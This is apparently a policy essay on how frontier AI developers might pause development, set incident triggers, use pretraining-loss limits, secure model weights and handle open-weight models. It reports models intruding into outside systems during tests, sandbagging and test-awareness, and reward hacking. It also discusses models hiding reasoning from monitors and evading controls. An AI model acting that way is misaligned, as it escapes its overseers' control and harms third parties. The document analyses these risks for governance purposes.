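Incidents have the advantage that nobody has to guess what the model might do. The difficulty is in the definition. Anthropic's June framework lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", which developers would have to report within 15 days:

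- theft of a model's weights, or malicious changes to them;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The intrusions Anthropic disclosed in July would probably not qualify. Nobody was hurt or lost any model weights, and Claude did not have to deceive anyone, because the test environment was already online. OpenAI's lawyers could make a similar case about Hugging Face. A better definition for a stopping rule would include any unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems, whatever the damage.

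An incident trigger also gives a company a reason to search less, because finding an incident would require it to stop training. Anthropic found its cases only because it searched more than 140,000 test runs. The rule should therefore require searches at fixed intervals, preferably by someone whose bonus does not depend on the next release.

### Why testing can miss a dangerous ability

For most dangers, capability tests remain the best trigger for stopping, but a low score is weaker evidence than a high one. A model that takes over a network in a test has the ability to do so, but one that fails may still have it if the testers didn't find the right instructions, give it the right tools or let it run long enough. After release, millions of users have months to find abilities that a small team missed in a few days of testing.

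Some tests can only approximate the danger. Many developers name in advance the abilities they would consider intolerable without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Nobody can test that ability directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a substitute in which novices simulate the main steps, some with the model's help and some without. If the simulation leaves out the step at which most real attackers fail, the result will overstate or understate the danger.

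Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, or deliberately do badly. Testers look only for abilities they have thought of, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects the next generation of models to have transformative abilities that "we may not be testing for" today.

Tests also become less informative as models improve. When a model solves nearly every task, the score shows only that its ability is at least as great as the test can measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report this problem for the abilities most relevant to self-improvement in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of Anthropic's safety tests for that model, Mowshowitz agreed with the company's decision to release it but called the process behind the decision close to failing. He doubted that the process would reliably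 give the right answer for Opus 5.

A rule can allow for this by taking effect when testers cannot rule out a danger, rather than when they have proved it. Anthropic took this approach in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make weapons. The safeguards were ready, so caution caused the company little difficulty. If they had not been ready, the same finding would have delayed the release, and the company would have been far more tempted to call the evidence inconclusive.

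### The dispute over pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers compare their models by pretraining loss, and published OpenAI's own figures. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, replied publicly on 4 December with his company's figures and a list of objections.

Pretraining loss shows how well a model predicts unfamiliar text before post-training. The model divides the text into short pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, and N is the number of tokens, then

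loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so either can be calculated from the other, and "log-perplexity" is another name for loss. Better models have lower losses, and a loss of 0.7 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 50%.

Pachocki sees progress in prediction as the main source of surprising new abilities. He expects further transformative abilities when OpenAI's models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, that none of them will cross until people can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. His example of a suitable milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having another program read the reasoning a model writes as it works.

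Little time may remain to agree on the first limit. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the exchange, gives a loss of 0.732 for OpenAI's best internal model in November. In the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since. At the recent rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the old rate, it would have taken about a year and a half to reach 0.70.

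Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. One is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which now produces much of a model's ability. 机器之心 gives the figures he uses, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the ECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
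| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that Anthropic's and OpenAI's losses are not comparable because the companies used different texts.

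Even on the same text, the way a model splits words into tokens can distort the result. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, each with a total loss of 180, but one splits it into 200 tokens and the other into 300. The first has an average loss of 0.9 per token and the second 0.6, so the second looks much better. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple limit per token would restrict Anthropic first. OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to adjust for. One way would presumably be to divide the total loss by the number of characters.

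Kaplan also expects companies to manipulate the loss if a rule uses it to limit them. They could change the last phase of pretraining or add other goals to it, so that the loss looks worse while the finished product works just as well. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so this would cost the company almost nothing. Kaplan argues that to get a lower capability score, a company would have to make its product worse or lie. That is too confident, because a company could also get a lower score by testing its model half-heartedly. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most alternatives. Either measure needs an outsider who can repeat the test.

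Kaplan's most important objection is that a limit on pretraining alone could make AI less safe, because companies would train smaller base models and then use more reinforcement learning on them. In reinforcement learning, any flaw in the rewards teaches the model to chase a score. Kaplan compared four recent Claude models in an automated audit that gives higher scores for worse behaviour. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67. Larger base models therefore seemed to behave better after similar post-training.

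Four models from one company are weak evidence, and Kaplan admits that Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising tests, so it may have behaved well only because it was being tested. OpenAI worries about the opposite effect, that a model which is better after pretraining can work out more without writing it down, leaving less for a monitor to see. Kaplan concedes that both companies have found signs of this, but he expects monitoring models to improve as well.

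The companies also differ over when to slow down. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer would stop at an agreed level of capability and wait for better monitoring, however long that took. Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning, but add capability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. It would also give embedded evaluators access to unreleased models and make developers wait before using each new model for capability research. A developer could train the model before this delay began, and the delay would end on a fixed date unless something else extended it.

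OpenAI's approach would give more protection if developers could agree on the limit and the milestone, neither of which exists yet. Stein-Perlman thinks a limit on capability is the wrong kind of rule because methods keep improving while it is in place, and he would prefer to cap computing power. Anthropic's measures more closely track what a model can do, but each would still need a threshold and an action before it could stop anything.

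The two proposals could work together. A rule could require a developer to test earlier and more often when loss falls, and use the test results to determine whether it has to stop. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, argues that the share of development done by AI and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as model performance. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on both, so one company already has some of the data a broader rule would need.

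### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic had a stopping rule long before this dispute, in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the first safety framework from a frontier developer. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous they could be and set protections for each level. If Anthropic became able to train a model before it had the matching protections, it would pause. Competition could justify an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and Anthropic would have consulted governments first.

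In October 2024 Anthropic rewrote the policy and widened that exception in a footnote. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, reasoning that it would then add little to the total risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the danger openly and press the US government to act. Anthropic also extended the maximum time between full assessments from three months to six.

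The February 2026 version removed the automatic pause. Anthropic would now delay development if its leaders judged both that the risk of catastrophe was significant and that the company was ahead of its rivals. Semafor described this as a move from a binary trigger to more flexible responses, and quoted a board member who no longer wanted the company to tie itself "to the mast".

Anthropic gave several reasons. An executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", since the least careful developers would then set the pace of development. The company had also found that it often could not tell from tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. And some of the protections it had planned for the most dangerous models, especially against theft by states, looked impossible for one company without government help. In place of the pause, it promised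 regular risk reports, a public plan for improving its safeguards, and recommendations for the whole industry.

Critics answered that the promise was meant for exactly these conditions, competition and uncertain tests. A binding rule is unnecessary when stopping is easy and the danger is obvious. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, feared that without sharp thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that prompted anyone to act. The uncertainty of the tests is a good reason to set a wider margin, but a weak one for dropping the threshold.

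The reference to a lead is easier to defend, since it fits the kind of pause that Bostrom finds relatively attractive. But the clause depends on a lead that Anthropic cannot measure. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on Anthropic's capability index and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, but Anthropic tested the two models under different settings. At the two rates of progress calculated for Mythos Preview, the three-point gap amounts to either 38 or 16 days of progress. Anthropic also had no score for OpenAI's unreleased November model, which might have closed or reversed the gap.

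Risk reports are a partial substitute for a threshold. They can describe dangers that no threshold anticipated, but they don't require any particular action. They also lag behind events. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* observes that Anthropic's August 2026 report covered events only up to 15 July, a long gap at the current pace of AI development. That report described an unreleased model that scored 62.8% on a test of whether it could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, up from 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Outside reviewers can check some of what the reports claim. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the February 2026 report, notes that the company's argument relied substantially on evidence the public could not see.

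### Rivals' behaviour and the Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to define the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards, and not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguards could keep its risks below those thresholds. Unlike the commitments, the companies' own frameworks make exceptions for what competitors do.

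| Document | What happens if a rival goes ahead without safeguards | Conditions for using the exception |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Nothing changes | No exception |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | A delay depends partly on whether Anthropic is ahead | Its leaders judge the lead and the risk |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI may adjust its requirements | It confirms that the risk has changed, says publicly that it is adjusting, finds no meaningful increase in overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival |
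| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Its use of the framework may depend on whether others adopt similar protocols | No specific steps |

OpenAI's clause is the most carefully drafted. OpenAI can use the clause only after a rival releases a dangerous system, and the public announcement would give critics something to challenge. Google DeepMind's wording is much broader, because the company could point to almost any developer with weaker protections. According to the technology news site InfoQ, OpenAI has since added a framework for managing safety over a model's life cycle, published on 18 November 2026.

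A company that used one of these exceptions could still claim to be keeping its Seoul promise, because it sets its own thresholds. It could raise a threshold on the grounds that a rival has already created the same risk, and then continue its work. Under the Seoul text, companies should consider the views of their home governments and other trusted outsiders when they set thresholds, but none of these is given a veto. To remove this loophole, a company would have to define its thresholds by the harm a model could do and let someone else approve any change to them.

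## Setting security requirements

A stopping rule binds only the company that adopted it, so someone who steals the model can run it without safeguards while its developer waits. Anthropic is therefore using part of its six-week delay to protect its model weights. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with safety and security by January.

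### Keeping thieves out and keeping experiments in

Security measures must prevent the theft of a model's weights or the research secrets behind them. They must also prevent a model under test from reaching computers its developer never meant it to reach, as several models did in the summer of 2026.

Some controls hinder both a thief trying to send model weights out and an AI agent trying to contact a stranger's server. For example, as part of a security drive that began in April 2026, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, so a connection works only if someone has allowed it.

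Some controls help prevent either theft of a model's weights or harmful actions by the model, but not both. Anthropic, for example, limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. If the limit were one megabit per second, copying a one-terabyte model would take about three months, which gives the company time to notice. But a ten-kilobyte message would leave in less than a tenth of a second, so the limit would barely slow an agent sending commands to another computer. A sealed test environment can contain such an agent, but it doesn't stop an employee with access to the weights from stealing them.

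Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work as part of a security drive. Most teams had met strict targets by early summer, but Anthropic later admitted that the drive had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where its July incidents happened. It now wants partners to check that the environment is sealed before every test and to run a monitor that can end the test. It also wants them to phrase limits as instructions rather than as claims about the environment, because it thinks the false claim that Claude was offline may have led the model to doubt whether the systems it saw were real.

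A developer should set separate requirements for preventing theft of model weights and for limiting what a model can reach during testing. It can test the first by hiring a team to try to steal a copy of the weights, and the second by having staff check what the model can reach.

### How theft defeats restraint

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains that a thief who has a model's weights needs only computing power and knowledge of the model's design to run it, and may be able to infer the design from the weights. RAND put the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief avoids the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4, and also escapes the developer's monitoring.

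Nobody can reverse the loss either. According to RAND, a leading model had permanently leaked at least once, and perhaps twice, by 2024. RAND cites reports about models from Meta and the French developer Mistral.

Theft can also speed up a rival's development of new models. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* warns that internal models designed to automate AI research could help Chinese developers build the next generation. A rival that stole such a model could use it to overtake a developer that had paused to study it.

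Holding back a finished model also gives thieves more time to steal it. If the chance of theft is 2% a month, the chance over a year is 22%. At 0.2% a month, it is 2.4%. Postponing the training run avoids this risk because there is no model to steal, but the methods for building it still need protection.

### The five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and identified 38 methods attackers could use to obtain model weights. It then defined five security levels (SLs), each based on the strongest attacker it should withstand. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

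| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept on servers and never on laptops, encrypted transfers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that makes copying difficult, approval by several people, two independent layers of defence |
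| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights even while in use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, eight independent layers |

RAND makes weaker claims for its higher security levels. An SL3 system can "likely" stop the attackers listed, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them. The experts also disagreed much more about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the low tens, which others called unnecessary or impractical.

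Strong security in one area does not make up for a gap in another. If a company protects its main copy of the model weights well but a researcher keeps a second copy on an ordinary server, a thief will target that server. RAND's most urgent recommendations therefore include keeping all copies on a few monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. RAND thought a company could carry out most of the urgent recommendations within about a year.

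In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5, the highest security level, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. It suggested that developing and installing the necessary protections might take five years.

### How close the highest level is

Two publications from 2026 revise that estimate. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes SL5 facilities for running models that are already trained, and says that existing technology is enough to build them. These facilities would use hardware that lets data flow in only one direction and mathematical proofs that key components work as intended. They would also have limited connections, fixed software and tightly restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but nobody could do ordinary frontier research there. RAND is still urging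 others to begin detailed design and prototypes, so its claim has not been tested against a real attacker.

Training is harder to protect because researchers constantly change the code and move large amounts of data. In March, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of security requirements for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They assume an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and the support of a state. Their group, the SL5 Task Force, wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

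Under the draft, training and internal use would happen on a network with no outside connection. The weights would be kept in still more isolated enclaves, each in a single building, and any large transfer between enclaves would travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this may rule out training one model across several sites. They also do not know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough, or whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned training data. Chips are another obstacle, because makers need years to add security features and do not claim that their current commercial designs can withstand physical attack.

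The draft covers defence against spies better than containment of misaligned models. It treats a misaligned model as a kind of insider, and many defences against spies would hinder such a model too, but it leaves measures specific to misaligned AI for later versions. A company that met this draft in full would still need its own plan for containing experiments.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, on the present course, SL5 will probably arrive after AI systems have automated AI research. This is easy to believe, given Anthropic's estimate that Claude already led about a quarter of its research work in August 2026. If a developer needs six months to activate SL5, even after years of construction, it also has to set the trigger for activation at least six months before the model becomes dangerous.

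### What developers have reached

Companies rarely describe their security using RAND's security levels (SLs). In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, the speaker said that developers' levels were "not publicly stated anywhere" and that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, which would fail even SL2. An earlier outside estimate, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, placed most companies at SL2 or SL3.

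Anthropic has published the most detail about its security measures. When it activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it described more than 100 controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. This aim is close to RAND's SL3. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* mentions that two people must approve access to the model weights and that company computers run only approved software. In 2026, Anthropic went further by reducing the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and by making internal services verify each other's identity. It did this partly because it thought its newest models would attract well-resourced attackers.

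Anthropic also recommends stronger security than it claims to have. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that in the February 2026 version of its safety framework, Anthropic names SL4 as a standard for the industry and calls for protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive.

Other companies had promised less. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, reported in its proposal for a national effort to reach SL5 that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. It also reported that OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures or benchmarks for its own dangerous models. OpenAI has since tightened the isolation of its training, but its published account deals mainly with containing its own agents. A board that wants to know how well a rival protects its weights still has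 very little information.

### Protecting research secrets

Thieves who cannot get a model's weights may instead steal the methods used to develop it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's five security levels to these methods. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power language models needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months because of better methods. Stealing one method that halved it again would therefore give a thief roughly eight months of average progress.

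A company can lock away model weights, which are a huge file, but a research idea may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, and many employees need to know it. The researchers identified 44 ways such knowledge can leak, and the experts they consulted thought people were as much of a problem as computers. For example, an employee might reveal too much at a conference or in casual conversation.

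The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that each team learns only what it needs. At the lower levels, this resembles normal business practice. At the two highest levels, a company would need isolated buildings and thorough vetting, and have to restrict remote work, travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting secrets to reduce productivity more than protecting weights, because the secrets are part of so much daily work. They suggest that a company might reasonably choose the fourth level for its weights and only the second for its research ideas.

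Strict limits on sharing knowledge between teams could also reduce safety, because warnings could more often fail to reach the people who need them, as one did at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. A developer that adopts such limits should still give safety staff and outside evaluators access to information across teams, even though each person with access could leak it.

### An example: choosing a level for one model

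Suppose a company has trained but not released a model that finds software flaws better than any product on sale and does about a third of the company's research. RAND lists three factors to consider when choosing a security level: what the model can do, whether its abilities could threaten national security or competitiveness, and whether comparable abilities are already available elsewhere.

Criminals would want this model for extortion, such as locking a hospital's computers and demanding a ransom. A hostile state could use it to attack power grids and do AI research. We assume that theft by criminals would cause $5 billion of harm, that theft by a state would cause $20 billion, and that a year of the company's research is worth $10 billion.

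The chances of theft and most of the costs in the table are also invented. Only the cost of SL5 is loosely based on a source, IFP's estimate that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. The figure used here is an assumed $30 billion spread over ten years. The slowdown in research rises from 1% at SL2 to 3% at SL3, 10% at SL4 and 30% at SL5. All amounts are in billions of dollars a year.

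| Level | Chance criminals steal it | Chance a state steals it | Expected harm | Price of protection | Lost research | Total | Total if the company bears a fifth of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | 20% | 40% | 9.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 9.15 | 1.95 |
| SL3 | 3% | 30% | 6.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 6.60 | 1.68 |
| SL4 | 0.5% | 10% | 2.03 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 3.63 | 2.01 |
| SL5 | 0.1% | 2% | 0.41 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.41 | 6.08 |

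SL4 has the lowest total cost to society, and it remains the best choice if the harm from theft is between 28% and 270% of the amounts assumed. Below that range, SL3 is cheaper. The harm could fall that far if an equally capable model became free to download, because a thief would then gain very little. Above the range, SL5 is worth its price. The harm might well be that high for a model that could run nearly all of AI research, and Thiergart and colleagues give a developer close to having such a model as the main case for SL5.

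The last column shows why a company may choose too low a level. If the company bears only a fifth of the harm, SL3 is its cheapest option, and everyone else carries most of the remaining risk. IFP makes the same argument in general terms. For example, a foreign state might plant a hidden flaw in a model for use in wartime without affecting the company's profits in peacetime. IFP adds that a company that spends heavily on security alone falls behind competitors that don't. Both are reasons for a government or funder, rather than the developer, to set the level.

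Half the cost of SL5 in this example is lost research. A company that wants to slow down anyway might not count all of that as a loss. If it counts none of it, the total falls to $3.41 billion for SL5 and $2.63 billion for SL4, and the gap shrinks from $2.8 billion to $0.8 billion. Pacing and strong security are therefore more compatible than their separate costs suggest, provided that safety research keeps most of its speed.

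Published figures on actual costs are incomplete. Fortune reports outside estimates that OpenAI spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing power to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, which is small for a company of its size. Its engineers' time and the delay to its models probably cost far more.

The company has to choose a security level before it trains the model. If it discovers afterwards that it needs SL4 but has only SL3, it can move the weights into isolated storage and barely use them until SL4 protection is ready. IFP suggests that small government-backed facilities could take in such models in an emergency. Requiring the right security level before training starts would avoid the emergency.

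### Distillation: a leak that a vault does not close

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer doesn't need access to the strong model's weights. The method is also cheap. If a million tokens of answers cost $10, ten million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $100,000, plus the cost of training the new model.

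Distillation is often harmless, as when a company distils its own large model into a smaller one that is cheaper to run. The dispute is about copying a competitor's model without permission. The Cipher Brief mentions claims that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on outputs from ChatGPT. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, published on 27 July 2026, Amodei described "industrial-scale distillation operations" backed by an authoritarian state. He thinks distillation can bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones, but not level with them, and that it partly defeats the limits on selling advanced chips to China.

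Three days earlier, Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), signed by many technology companies, had already defended distillation as a widely used technique in a long tradition of building on existing technology. The signatories accept that unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models are a legitimate concern, but want targeted legal and commercial remedies instead of sweeping restrictions. Amodei answered that he wants targeted measures too.

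The two sides are closer than the tone of the debate suggests, but neither says exactly where lawful use ends. One workable test would be whether the original developer gave permission. Accusations are also hard to verify, because the accusing company usually holds the records of who asked its model what. A government that intends to punish distillation would need to examine those records independently.

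If Amodei is right about the effects of distillation, a developer that sells its best model lets competitors catch up and then has less room to slow down for safety. RAND's SL3 includes a limit on how many questions one account may ask, but the experts were very unsure how well such defences work. Delaying release is more reliable because outsiders have no access to the model, but it costs the company revenue and protects the model only until it goes on sale.

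### The dispute over openness

Everything so far assumes that a developer should keep its weights secret. Many companies publish theirs, and these open-weight models need no protection from theft. In July 2026 a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, came close to the best American models, and reports followed that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese models. In response, 235 companies, including Nvidia and Amazon, signed an open letter, by the count in *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

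Google and OpenAI signed too, although they keep their own best models closed. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier developer to decline, leaving it alone in defending a business model that all three companies depend on. Critics accused Anthropic of wanting to protect that business from competition. Amodei replied that he had "never advocated" a ban, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

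The signatories' best argument is that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Claude's intrusions support this, since two of the victims had not noticed them. But publishing the weights would not have revealed the intrusions either, because they happened during private tests. Outsiders needed to know what the company was doing, and a company can report its incidents and let evaluators in while keeping the weights secure. It can also misuse security as an excuse to withhold information. For example, Anthropic redacted an entire appendix of its February 2026 Risk Report, and readers cannot judge whether it had to.

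Open weights do let researchers anywhere study the model itself, look for weaknesses and develop safeguards without asking its maker. Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, but he doubts that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop. Anyone who downloads a model can strip out its safeguards, and its maker cannot take it back or watch how people use it. The letter concedes most of this. For models that are dangerous to publish, a developer could let selected researchers study the weights inside its own secure systems. That would preserve some independent study, but the developer would choose who gets access.

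The signatories also say that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models. This is plausible for software, where a defender who finds a flaw first can repair it. Amodei thinks biology may be different. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, whereas making and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well. Neither side can settle this by argument, and the answer probably depends on the danger.

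Restricted access also concentrates power. At SL5, perhaps a few dozen people could work directly with the most capable models, and in IFP's plan the government would own the buildings. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's commentary *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* finds Anthropic's concerns about hacking credible but warns that restrictions may favour large AI companies and will not keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated actors. Good security can slightly reduce the danger of concentrated power. If two people must approve every use of the weights, including any by the chief executive, no single person can take the model for private ends. This rule offers no protection if the people in charge act together, so someone outside the company has to have a say.

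Small laboratories object that they cannot pay for strict security. Tying the security level to a model's capabilities would solve this for most of them. A university group with a modest model needs only SL1 or SL2, and much of SL1 comes with ordinary cloud services. Amodei would likewise exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, from mandatory safety tests. A small company that wants to train a dangerous model would still need strict security. It could rent space in a shared secure facility if one existed, and governments could pay for security tools that every developer may use, as IFP proposes. Without such help, a strict requirement would keep small companies from building frontier models and so reduce competition, but waiving it for them would give thieves an easier place to steal the same capabilities.

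Amodei proposes testing every sufficiently capable model before release, whether its weights are open or closed. This is fairer than a ban on open weights and deals with the danger more directly. An open release should require stronger evidence of safety, because a company can still switch off a closed model if it finds a problem. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that China would have to take part.

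## Making ethical principles a condition of research

A developer that secures its model against theft can still use it in ways its own staff think are wrong. Ethical principles are supposed to prevent this, but most are too general to stop any particular project.

### From a value to a condition

Suppose a laboratory believes that people, not machines, should decide whom to kill. Turning that belief into a condition on its research takes four steps.

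1. The laboratory states the value. Nearly everyone can agree with it, including companies that sell weapons.
2. It writes a rule that someone could break. For example, no staff or chips may go to a system that can attack human targets unless a person approves each attack.
3. It reviews each project before work starts. Someone who does not profit from the contract reads the proposal and asks the customer how the system will work.
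4. It attaches a consequence. The project gets no chips until the reviewer approves it, and a manager who starts early loses the budget.

Even a rule that a person must approve every attack needs judgement. If the system ranks targets and an officer has ten seconds to approve each one, the arrangement meets the rule, but the officer may not have decided anything. The laboratory would have to add a minimum time for each decision, or let the reviewer reject arrangements that satisfy only the rule's wording.

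### How far existing documents go

The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 mostly state values without setting conditions for research. The first of the 23 principles, as reprinted in Principus' *Asilomar Principles* (2019), is that research should create "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". The second is that investments in AI should come with funding for research on its beneficial use, but it sets no amount. A funder could easily make the second principle a condition by requiring, for example, that a tenth of every grant go to such research.

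The principles are vague partly because of how they were chosen. As New Atlas' *Move over Asimov* describes, the Future of Life Institute surveyed people before the conference, drafted a list from their answers and kept only the points that 90% of the scientists there accepted. A principle that would have stopped the work of even a tenth of them was unlikely to make the list. The list plausibly informed later discussions of AI safety and governance, as Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *The Asilomar AI Principles* says, but that is much easier than stopping a project.

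Google went further in 2018, under pressure from its staff. It had been developing AI for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition against the partnership in April and dozens resigned the following month. Google decided not to renew the contract. In June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of principles that he called "concrete standards that will actively govern our research" (Coldewey, 2018, *Google introduces 'AI principles' that prohibit its use in weapons*).

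Google's *AI Principles* listed applications that the company would not design or deploy, including weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people. A missile guidance system would clearly break that rule, but Project Maven might not have, since software that labels objects in drone footage does not injure anyone directly. The rule on general harm was looser, because it let Google proceed if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The rule on surveillance excluded only technologies that violated "internationally accepted norms", which governments do not agree on.

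The principles had some effect. In December 2018 Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, wrote that the company had completed more than 100 reviews of products and deals and had held back a general-purpose facial recognition service. Two months earlier Google had withdrawn from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the required certifications, so the principles may not have been the deciding factor.

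Google removed the list on 4 February 2025, which Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) notes was just weeks into Donald Trump's second presidency. In the replacement, quoted by Jersey Evening Post (2025), Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" in line with widely accepted principles of international law, among other things. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, described the change as coming amid a "global competition" for leadership in AI, according to Fortune (2025). Senator Markey's office called the new language vague in a letter. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, made the same complaint in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) and described the change as a broken promise.

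Google may have had good reasons, since democratic countries need capable armed forces and someone to supply them. But it could drop the rule whenever it became inconvenient, and nobody outside the company had a say. A notice period would have made the promise more reliable. If changes to a company's principles took effect only a year after it announced them, staff, customers and legislators would have time to respond, and the company could not rewrite a rule to win a contract already on offer.

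Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which it opened for six weeks of public consultation on 14 September 2026, has sharper rules than any of these. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, a consultant's reading for organisations that buy AI, picks out several:

- a model must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown;
- it must not hide information from human auditors or obscure the record of its actions;
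- when it works on its own, it must stop at an agreed point and may not restart without new authorisation;
- if it could finish a task only by seriously violating the code, it must fail the task.

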